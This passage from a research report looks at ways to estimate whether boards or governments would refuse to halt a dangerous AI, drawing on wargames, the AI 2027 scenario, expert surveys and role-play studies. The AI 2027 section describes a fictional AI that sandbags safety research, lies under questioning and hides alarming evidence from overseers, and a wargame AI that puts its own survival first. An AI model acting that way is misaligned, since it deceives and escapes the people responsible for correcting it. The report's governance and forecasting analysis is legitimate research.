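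The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they acknowledge pushing the story in particular directions. They also shared lessons between games, so their memories are not independent. Some of the results come from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early, and made technology advance faster than they themselves expected. If the American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra dice roll for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. If the roll fails, the government loses one way of halting the company, partly because of the facilitator's view of American politics.

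### How role briefs can settle the result

The AI Futures Project's game has more players. About a dozen people took part in the session that Adler describes, with one playing the US president, another a chief of staff and another the entire AI safety community. A member of the project's team ran the game, and the AI grew more capable on a fixed timetable. Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice determined that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

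Rolling for the AI's values could be useful for measuring refusal, because in some games the AI is harmless. With enough games, researchers could compare how often players halt dangerous systems with how often they halt safe ones. A group that shuts down everything has a refusal rate of zero, but it may be bad at judging warnings.

One player has compared two of these games. In the first, the organisers made the American leadership far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than they expect it to be in reality. The Americans led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent country, and the other players acted roughly as they expected their characters to act. There was no successful pause, and the AIs won easily.

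The contrast arose because the United States had more computing power and more influence. If talks failed, it could accept some risk of an AI takeover and expect to win the race, so China had little to offer it. China couldn't even get Brazil to back its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the Americans. When the United States proposed the pause, China welcomed almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have played the second game more boldly, though it had only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was due to arrive.

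With one game of each kind, the difference could also come from the players or the dice. But the organisers of the first game told the president to be worried, competent and in favour of a pause, which nearly guaranteed one. The second game is not an unambiguous case of refusal. The American companies' safety tests failed to reveal that their AI was misaligned, so the Americans may never have had a clear warning.

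A game can still estimate how often leaders of a given kind refuse, but the probability that such leaders are in office has to come from another source. Suppose that worried leaders refuse 10% of the time and unworried ones 80%. If organisers brief players to be worried in half of their games and unworried in the other half, they will see refusals in 45%. If worried leaders would hold office in only one real crisis in five, the probability of refusal in a real crisis is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 66%. The average over the games would therefore be too low even if every player behaved realistically.

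In the Washington game mentioned earlier, players unplugged servers around the world, but too late to stop a rogue AI. The game shows that players do not always race. Participants included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. According to one participant, the players had also switched off the AIs that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. That risk gives decision-makers a defensible reason to refuse a complete shutdown. Some of the players whom Smith and colleagues observed at RAND had a similar worry when they asked for AI-enabled defences.

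These three games ended in a pause, a failure to pause and a late shutdown. One refusal in three games is a poor estimate of the refusal rate, because the briefs and warnings differed and players probably write about the games they found most interesting. A better test would hold the warning fixed, assign the briefs at random and run each one many times. Language models could play the repeated games cheaply, if their choices turned out to resemble people's.

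### The vote in *AI 2027*

Unlike a wargame, a written scenario has no players who might surprise its writers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and threw out many drafts before they had one they found plausible. They also ran tabletop exercises, which forced them to be more concrete. The project's games now use the scenario's timetable, so if a game and the scenario both end in refusal, that should count as less than two independent pieces of evidence.

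The story's central decision resembles the invented board meeting that opens this report. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has built Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and runs much of the company's daily business and its cybersecurity. In September 2027, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 does better on some safety research tasks when random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires, but such probes are prone to false alarms.

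The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to an older model. The company's leaders are interested but don't do it. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that an AI takeover is a serious possibility if the company keeps trusting it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, suggests more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company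 continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let p be the chance of a takeover if Agent-4 stays on, and q the chance of a takeover by somebody else's AI if OpenBrain stops alone. Let L be the harm from a takeover and C the harm from losing the lead. Stopping is worth it if (p − q) × L is greater than C. If L is 100, C is 20, p is 0.3 and the rival poses no danger, stopping avoids 30 units of expected harm and causes 20, so the committee should stop. If the Chinese AI would still pose a risk of 0.15, stopping avoids only 15, and the committee should carry on. The executives question the estimate of p and emphasise C, while the chief executive promises that a compromise would lower p with almost no loss of the lead. In the story that promise is false, but the committee can't tell.

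In the alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, to "slow down and reassess", because of public pressure and its own fears. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate and brings in outside researchers. It shuts Agent-4 down only after the researchers question isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies. Even after the shutdown, according to a footnote, the company enlists Agent-4's help in training its replacement.

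Whether the slowdown ending counts as a refusal depends on the deadline. If the deadline is the end of the meeting, the votes in both endings are refusals, since Agent-4 is still running after each. If it is the end of 2027, which AI 2027 describes as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control in the race ending, the slowdown ending contains a halt, or a partial halt if the later use of Agent-4 counts. The committee in the slowdown ending chose a step between carrying on and shutting Agent-4 down, and it worked because there was still time to collect more evidence.

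The story also has more than one refusal. In September, OpenBrain's leaders decline to shelve Agent-4, and in October the committee votes to keep it. In November, China offers major concessions for a treaty to pause AI. The American public mostly favours negotiating, but the company's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

A crisis with several decision points gives people several chances to shut the AI down. If they refuse 70% of the time at each of three points, independently, they refuse all three only 0.7³ = 34% of the time. But Kokotajlo and colleagues give reasons to expect each refusal to make the next more likely. By November in their scenario, the committee has decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. Agent-4's successor also keeps alarming evidence from reaching the committee. If the second and third refusals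 each have a probability of 90%, the chance of refusing all three rises to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 57%. Forecasters should therefore specify whether an estimate covers one meeting or the whole crisis.

The vote in AI 2027 shows only the authors' judgement, since they chose both its outcome and its margin. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. So they seem to have thought refusal more likely than not in that situation, but they give no probability for it. They also think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, in which case there would be no warning to reject.

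### A recommended deal and a closer race

The AI Futures Project's next big scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), ends much better than its 2025 scenario but is even less useful as a forecast. It describes "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project considers the plan plausible enough to aim for, but calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The endings differ because the scenarios have different purposes, not because the project became more optimistic about governments.

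Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and share nearly everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. His comment is a fairly strong reason not to treat the scenario as evidence that governments would agree.

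The plan is more useful as a list of what might have to change. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, calls joint regulation with China the plan's linchpin. In the story, the American government becomes convinced that AI is getting out of hand, but analysts keep insisting that China will continue if America slows down alone. In the earlier arithmetic, a verified deal lowers both the loss from stopping (C) and the remaining risk (q). If it cuts C from 20 to 5 and q from 0.15 to 0.05, stopping avoids 25 units of harm for a loss of 5, so the same committee, with the same evidence about its own AI, would now have good reason to stop.

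In the project's story of competing superhuman AIs, the leader is only a month ahead. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a two-month lead and loses all of it by replacing Agent-4 with a weaker model. The company recovers only because the president has five American competitors sell it most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. With a one-month lead, the same decision would presumably leave the company behind.

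The scenarios suggest that a question about the probability of refusal should specify how far behind the nearest rival is and whether that rival would stop too. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present an interview in which Kokotajlo discusses the most likely alternatives to Plan A, some good and some disastrous. A forecaster would also need probabilities for those alternatives, because a deal that makes refusal unlikely is of little help if the deal itself is unlikely.

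### Why a detailed story seems likely

A scenario can show that a path to refusal is internally consistent and reveal motives that an abstract discussion would miss. In *AI 2027*, for example, the chief executive's compromise lets committee members vote to continue while feeling that they have responded to the warning. But the details that make a scenario useful also tend to make it seem more probable than it is.

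Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. A story with six steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones have happened, has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%, even though every step seems likely to the reader. People often rate a specific combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found it even among professional forecasters in the early 1980s. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

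*AI 2027* supplies many such causes. A reader who pictures the leaked memo, the rival two months behind and the narrow vote may conclude that a committee would very probably refuse. A careful reader may make the opposite mistake and conclude that refusal is unlikely because this exact story is very unlikely. But a committee could refuse for many other reasons, and the probability of refusal has to include them all. Plan A can mislead in the same ways about the chance of a deal.

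The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same story up to the vote, so researchers could use them to measure how a scenario's ending affects readers' estimates. They could randomly assign readers to the race ending, the slowdown ending or neither, and then ask all of them how likely a real committee would be to refuse. The readers would have the same facts about the decision, so any systematic difference between the groups would come from the ending they had read.

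The result would matter outside psychology because the scenario has reached people who might one day face such a decision. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. A reader in his position might come to see refusing a shutdown as normal, or might remember how the race ending turned out and vote to stop.

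## Asking experts and insiders for probabilities

No panel of experts seems to have estimated how likely a board or a government is to refuse a feasible halt. Forecasters have answered related questions, such as whether a government will restrict an AI model before its release, and hundreds of officials and researchers have answered surveys about AI risk. None of their answers can replace that estimate, but the studies show how researchers could obtain one, and some contain mistakes that a study of refusal would need to avoid.

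### One workshop, step by step

The simplest way to consult a group is to ask everyone for a probability and average the answers, but people may understand the question differently, and if they talk first, the most confident person may sway the rest. Structured protocols try to prevent both problems. In the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), experts estimate a probability alone, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates privately. The organisers then average the revised estimates.

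*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop that followed this protocol. The workshop was about whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold.

The organisers first defined a government-led project as one in which the government both decides when to start and stop developing the model and acquires the finished model. The power to halt a private company's training run would not be enough. Participants also had to assume that the first such AI would come from the United States by the end of 2035.

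The organisers then drew up a list of 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on American AI policy, with experience at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and AI companies.

After some training in expressing uncertainty, each participant worked alone and wrote down a probability, the reasons for it and a 90% interval. Because an interval around the probability of a one-off event is an odd thing to ask for, the organisers asked participants to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the available information and give the range they were 90% sure would contain that forecaster's answer.

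The organisers then revealed all the estimates and reasons under pseudonyms, which makes it easier to disagree with somebody senior. They showed the group data on 35 past American innovations, led a discussion and collected the final estimates. They didn't seek a consensus, whereas another common protocol, SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), ends with the group agreeing on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. IDEA may be the better choice for estimating the probability of refusal, because it would show any lasting disagreement between former directors and outside researchers, which would be worth knowing about.

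The average answer was 34%, with an average interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The historical data led most people to raise their estimates, since the government had led 78% of the past megaprojects, though only 23% of the past AI developments. But nobody changed their estimate much, and first estimates predicted final ones very well, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit).

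The 34% is a forecast about who will be in charge, so it could be used to weight the refusal rates of different decision-makers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments refuse 40% of feasible halts and company boards refuse 60%, and that the government decides only if it leads the project. The overall refusal probability is then 0.34 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.6 = 53%. At the ends of the interval, 11% and 61%, it would be 58% and 48%. The uncertainty about who will be in charge therefore changes the result by only 10 percentage points, though it would matter more if governments and boards behaved very differently.

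The workshop's organisers also asked which part of the government would control a government-led project. Several participants at first missed that they were supposed to assume such a project existed, so their early answers were useless. Participants could make the same mistake with a question about refusal, which asks them to assume both that the trigger has occurred and that a halt is feasible. Anyone who overlooks these conditions will probably estimate the chance that a warning arrives and a board then refuses, which is much smaller than the conditional probability being asked for. It would be sensible to have participants restate the question in their own words before they give an estimate.

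### Weighting experts by their record

Weighting all experts equally gives careless experts as much influence as careful ones. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised his "classical model" to fix this. Experts first answer seed questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

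These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the actual shares sᵢ. The mismatch between them is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

With N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. The organisers calculate it by comparing 2N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but organisers often give no weight to experts whose calibration score is too low.

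Here are three invented experts who have each answered 20 seed questions.

| Expert | True answers in each of the four ranges | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 65% |
| B | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 35% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0% |

Half of the true answers fell outside Expert C's ranges, which should have contained nine in ten. C is badly overconfident, so the model removes C from the average, even though C gave the narrowest ranges and might well sound the most knowledgeable in a meeting.

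There is no set of past AI halts to draw seed questions from, so nobody can tell which experts are like C. Organisers could borrow questions from other fields. They might ask what share of unstable landings pilots abort (about 3%, according to the finding Perez cites), or how many days carmakers took to recall a faulty model after the first internal warning. Experts who do well on these questions presumably know something about how institutions treat bad news. But organisers would have to assume that these experts are also good at predicting what an AI company's board would do, and the model can't test that assumption.

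The record of forecasts about AI is not encouraging. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) expected certain AI capabilities no earlier than 2030, even though models had already reached some of them. An expert who underestimates the pace of AI progress will tend to imagine a board with months to decide, and may underestimate how often the deadline passes during the discussion.

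Cooke's method also relies on people being able to give percentiles. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 national security practitioners for early, middle and late forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. Two people gave the three dates in reverse order, which was easy to fix. Another 17 gave dates that made no sense in either direction, such as an early forecast that fell after the middle one. Since even experienced practitioners made these mistakes, a study of refusal would need to set aside time for training.

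### A 50% forecast about restricting AI

The forecast closest to refusal comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts and forecasters. Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

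Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to voluntarily withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also expected the EU to use new powers under its AI Act from August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its publication. Two days after the round closed, the American government restricted two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released.

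The forecast includes cases where governments never have to decide whether to restrict a model, so it doesn't imply that they have a 50% chance of refusing. If no dangerous model appears before 2030, governments will have nothing to restrict or refuse. The same is true if a company receives a warning and voluntarily holds its model back. A government might also lack the legal power to block a release, in which case its failure to do so is not a refusal. Finally, the forecast is about new releases, and a government might find it much harder to switch off a model that millions of people already use.

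The 50% forecast is compatible with almost any view of how governments behave. Suppose that governments only restrict a release after a serious warning, and that at most one such warning arrives by 2030 while a restriction is feasible. If the warning arrives with probability t and governments refuse to act on it with probability r, the chance of a restriction is t × (1 − r). This is 50% if t is 0.5 and governments never refuse, but also if a warning is certain and governments refuse half the time. With three warnings, governments could refuse each with a probability of 79% and still restrict at least one release about half the time, because 1 − 0.79³ is about 0.51.

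A question that did ask for a refusal probability might read like this:

> Suppose by the end of 2030 an official testing body warns the American government in writing that an AI model in public use has probably been tampering with its own monitoring. The government has the legal power and the technical means to switch off every copy, but only if it gives the order within 72 hours. The nearest foreign rival is two months behind and has not agreed to stop. The first time this happens, what is the probability that the government does not order every copy switched off within the 72 hours?

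This version counts delays and partial halts as refusals. A second version that replaces "every copy" with "any copy" would count partial halts as compliance. Organisers should also ask separately how likely such a warning is and how likely it is that a halt would still be feasible. Otherwise, experts may let their views on these questions affect their answers about refusal.

Forecasts about companies have had the same gap. On the forecasting site Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. This doesn't show whether any of them refused to pause, because a company that found nothing dangerous would get the same result as one that found something and carried on.

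Small changes in a question's wording can change the quantity being estimated. In an earlier round of the expert panel, the organisers asked members what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of recent AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the organisers at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows why the two differ. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and that the panel would wrongly call slower progress rapid 20% of the time. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%, well above the expert's 23% chance of rapid progress. The survey question asked for a third quantity, the percentage of members who would pick "rapid".

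The organisers corrected their text after the criticism. But the scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it's hard to know what the 23% means. A study of refusal could easily go wrong in the same way. A hurried respondent could confuse the chance that a particular company's board refuses, the share of all boards that would refuse, and the share of experts who expect a refusal.

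### Breaking the question into a tree

Experts can use a conditional tree to divide a question that is too large to answer directly. They start with events that might happen fairly soon, then estimate how likely each one is and how it would change the probability of the final outcome. For refusal, the first branch could be whether the nearest rival agrees to stop too. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 25% chance that the rival agrees, and that a board would refuse 20% of the time if the rival agrees and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The overall probability of refusal should then be 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 50%. If the same expert had earlier said 30%, at least one of these numbers has to change, and working out which is often the most useful part of the exercise.

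The drawback is that a tree needs many answers, and experts have limited time. When the Forecasting Research Institute used this method to study AI risk, only four to six experts answered each node. With five people, the median is the third-highest answer, so inviting one different expert could have shifted it a good deal.

The experts in that study thought human extinction was more than twice as likely if there was first a "warning shot" in which AI took over administrative power. This puzzled readers, since one might expect a warning to make people more careful and the world safer. The small sample may be part of the explanation, and the experts may have doubted that such an event would provoke much of a response. A warning shot can also be evidence that AI is more dangerous than previously thought, even if the response to it reduces the danger.

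Suppose that AI is dangerous in one world out of five. A warning shot occurs in half of the dangerous worlds and in 5% of the safe ones. In a dangerous world, the chance of a catastrophe is 30% without a warning and 15% with one, because people respond. After a warning, the probability of being in a dangerous world is 0.10 / 0.14 = 71%, and the probability of a catastrophe is 0.71 × 0.15, or about 11%. Without a warning, the probability of a catastrophe is about 3.5%, by the same calculation. Catastrophe is therefore about three times as likely after a warning, even though a warning halves the chance of catastrophe in a dangerous world.

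A high probability of disaster after a warning does not mean that forecasters expect people to ignore the warning. To learn about refusal, organisers have to include the shutdown decision as a separate branch between the warning and the disaster.

### Who is on the panel

The choice of experts can matter more than the protocol. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics study and debate the risk for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

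The worried group were domain experts whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. If everyone held their group's final median view, a panel of eight worried members and three sceptics would average about 15%, while a panel with those numbers reversed would average about 6%, so the choice of members would determine much of the result. Larger panels have this problem too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

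This probably applies to refusal as well. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed partly because they had different expectations of how adequately society would respond to dangerous AI. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention after the release of GPT-4. Such people would presumably also revise their views on whether a government would order a halt.

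It would be better to recruit several distinct groups, such as former directors, crisis officials, AI researchers and professional forecasters, than to invite people at random, because very few people know how a board or a cabinet behaves under pressure. Each group's estimates should be published separately, since an average could hide a large disagreement, for example if people who have sat on boards gave 70% and people who haven't gave 20%.

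### What officials have said

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people who might one day have to advise on a halt or even order one. They invited 350 people through their professional networks and those of earlier respondents, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Of the 111 who did, 87% had worked for the American government, including former under secretaries and retired generals. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute who says her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach.

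The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The survey doesn't show whether respondents were imagining an AI that people would be unable to stop or one they would be unwilling to stop. None of its 58 findings is about whether officials would order a halt.

The survey came closest to the question when it asked how much risk of a catastrophe society should accept in return for leadership in AI. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the acceptable risk and the actual risk, 61% thought the actual risk was at or above their own limit. That is only about 34 people out of 111, so it doesn't show that most officials already want to stop. They were also comparing two abstract probabilities, with no system in front of them to switch off. An official could consider the national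 level of risk unacceptable and still argue against halting a particular model while China is catching up.

Publicity for the survey misreported a probability as a share of respondents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the survey itself, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave, so the median respondent thought it probably wouldn't happen. A published refusal probability is likely to be misreported in the same way, as the share of officials who would refuse.

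Answers like these also go out of date quickly. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before the news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. Officials might well have answered differently a month later.

Opinions about what people should do are even less like forecasts. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts, among other things, whether certain dangerous capabilities should determine if a company pauses development or shuts a system down. Of the 379 experts they invited, 166 responded. Most agreed that a company should disclose that it has crossed a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Many also expected conflicts of interest, with companies playing down risks to stay below the threshold. With experts divided on how a company should respond to a warning, its directors will easily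 find a respectable argument for continuing.

### What lab staff have said

Employees of AI companies know things that outside experts can only guess at, such as whether their leaders have overruled the safety team before. There doesn't seem to be any published survey of whether they think their employer would refuse a shutdown.

A public statement by lab staff in July 2026 is weaker evidence than it might appear. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatures on 28 July and counted 1,134. According to Fortune (2026), the statement asks Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but doesn't ask any company to slow down now. A policy expert who had talked to many of the signers told Fortune that "they don't want a pause." People also chose whether to sign, so the list can't show what share of all employees agrees.

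AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for employees of AI companies, has invited staff at six leading companies to fill in an anonymous questionnaire about how their employers handle concerns and what keeps people from speaking up. The answers could show whether a warning would reach the board, though AIWI doesn't list the board's likely response among the questionnaire's topics. Respondents don't have to name their company, which protects them but makes it hard to estimate anything about a particular employer.

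*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes asking lab staff whether they would sign any version of a pledge to stop work together if certain conditions are met. This would measure the employees' willingness to stop rather than their employer's. The employees' willingness could still affect whether the lab refuses a shutdown, because a board that expects its engineers to walk out has less to gain by refusing.

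Insiders also have reasons to give the approved answer. If a company has publicly promised to stop dangerous models, an employee who predicts that it won't is accusing its leaders of lying. Officials face similar pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that its respondents strongly supported mandatory regulation in an anonymous survey, but that this hasn't led to broad public calls for it. The lab staff's statement had 267 anonymous signatories, even though it didn't criticise any company by name. People who are asked to predict misconduct by their own employer will need stronger protection than a promise of confidentiality.

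### Protecting a sensitive answer

Randomised response gives people that protection by adding noise to their answers. Suppose a researcher asks the staff of an AI company whether this statement is true: "Our board would keep a model running after a warning like this one." Each respondent flips a coin that nobody else sees. Those who get heads say yes regardless of what they think, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody else can tell whether a particular yes is sincere.

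The researcher can still work out the overall share. If 62% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 12 from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 24%. An employer who obtained the answers could infer only a 39% chance (0.24 / 0.62) that a given person who said yes really expects a refusal. A no is more revealing, because only people who honestly disagree can give that answer. The researcher should therefore word the statement so that yes is the risky answer.

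The noise makes the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with about 8 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Getting the same precision would take roughly five times as many people, which would be difficult for a company's safety team and impossible for a board of ten.

The method also depends on people following instructions. Some respondents who get heads may still refuse to say yes because they worry about how it would look. If one in ten respondents who get heads says no, the share of yes answers falls to 57% and the estimate drops from 24% to 14%. A researcher can partly check for this by including a statement that is true of a known share of staff, such as "I joined in the past year."

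Even if the 24% estimate were perfect, it would measure the share of employees who expect a refusal, not the probability that the board would refuse. If every employee thought the board had a 40% chance of refusing, they might all honestly say that the statement is false, and the estimated share would be zero. A better statement would be "There is at least a 25% chance that our board would refuse." The researcher could give other employees the same statement with 50% or 75%, and use the three shares to work out roughly how employees' estimates are spread.

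A simpler technique is to ask people what most of their colleagues would say. This feels less like an accusation, so people may answer more frankly. But as with the panel's question about rapid progress, the answer combines respondents' beliefs about the board with their beliefs about their colleagues.

### Scoring forecasts of something that may never happen

Forecasters try harder and are more honest if somebody will check their answers. The usual check is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. If a forecaster gives a refusal probability of 0.7, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the board refuses and 0.7² = 0.49 if it orders the halt. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they believe.

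A conditional forecast can be scored only if its trigger occurs. If the organisers void the question when it doesn't, forecasters still do best by reporting the probabilities they believe, because a void question gives everyone the same reward. But if the trigger has only a 5% chance of occurring, there is a 95% chance that a careful forecast and a careless one will earn the same reward. Even if the trigger does occur, one refusal is weak evidence about whether 60% or 90% was the better forecast.

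In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Hadshar's summary of the results, participants gave their own forecasts for dates after 2030 and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The organisers scored them on their predictions of the others' answers. This "reciprocal scoring" let the organisers score participants without waiting until 2100 or for an AI crisis. There is some evidence that people who do well at it are also better at short-range forecasting.

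Scoring panelists on how well they predict each other's answers doesn't correct an error they share. If the true refusal probability is 60% but the panel believes it is 20%, the top score goes to whoever predicts 20%. A panelist who privately believes 60% can still get full marks by predicting 20%, but gets no credit for being right.

The method may also reward knowing the other participants. Superforecasters scored better than experts in the tournament, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. This matters because the high scorers were less worried about AI. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12%, but the median among the top-scoring fifth, which was only five people,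 was 3%. Those five may have had better judgement, or their views may have been closer to the general opinion.

Forecasts about exercises would be easier to check. Suppose researchers asked experts how many of twenty groups of officials would refuse a feasible halt in a tabletop exercise, then ran the exercise. They would have the answers within weeks, even if no real crisis ever came. Several such exercises, with different warnings and rivals, would provide seed questions for Cooke's model. The experts who did best would have shown that they can predict how people behave in a game, which is useful only if people behave in much the same way in a real crisis.

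## Experiments on whether simulated choices match real ones

People often choose differently when nothing is at stake. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and know it best from surveys in which people say they would pay more for something, such as protecting a nature reserve, than they actually pay. There have not yet been enough real AI shutdown crises to measure the bias by comparing them with games. But researchers have compared role-plays with real strikes, takeovers and a decision about a dangerous drug, and have watched people decide whether to switch off a robot that begs them not to.

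### Acting out real disputes

When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, a private competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the new companies. In the game, the executives behaved so differently from how they thought a market would and should work that Contact ignored the result. A Contact manager later admitted that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

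*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tests whether role-playing predicts real decisions. Green used six real disputes, each with a short description and a list of decisions the parties might have reached. Some participants and 21 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, read the descriptions and picked the decisions they thought most likely. Other participants, mostly students, formed groups, took one role each and argued the dispute out. Green counted each group's decision as its forecast.

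Random guessing would have matched the real decision 27% of the time. Unaided judges got 28% right and game theorists 37%, but the role-playing groups reached the real decision 64% of the time.

Several commentators suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to study. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for these three conflicts and five of the original disputes.

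| Dispute | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment by a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
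| Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players were more accurate than the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this happening would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. People tend to expect the opposite. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be, and the median guesses were 40% for role-players and 50% for game theorists.

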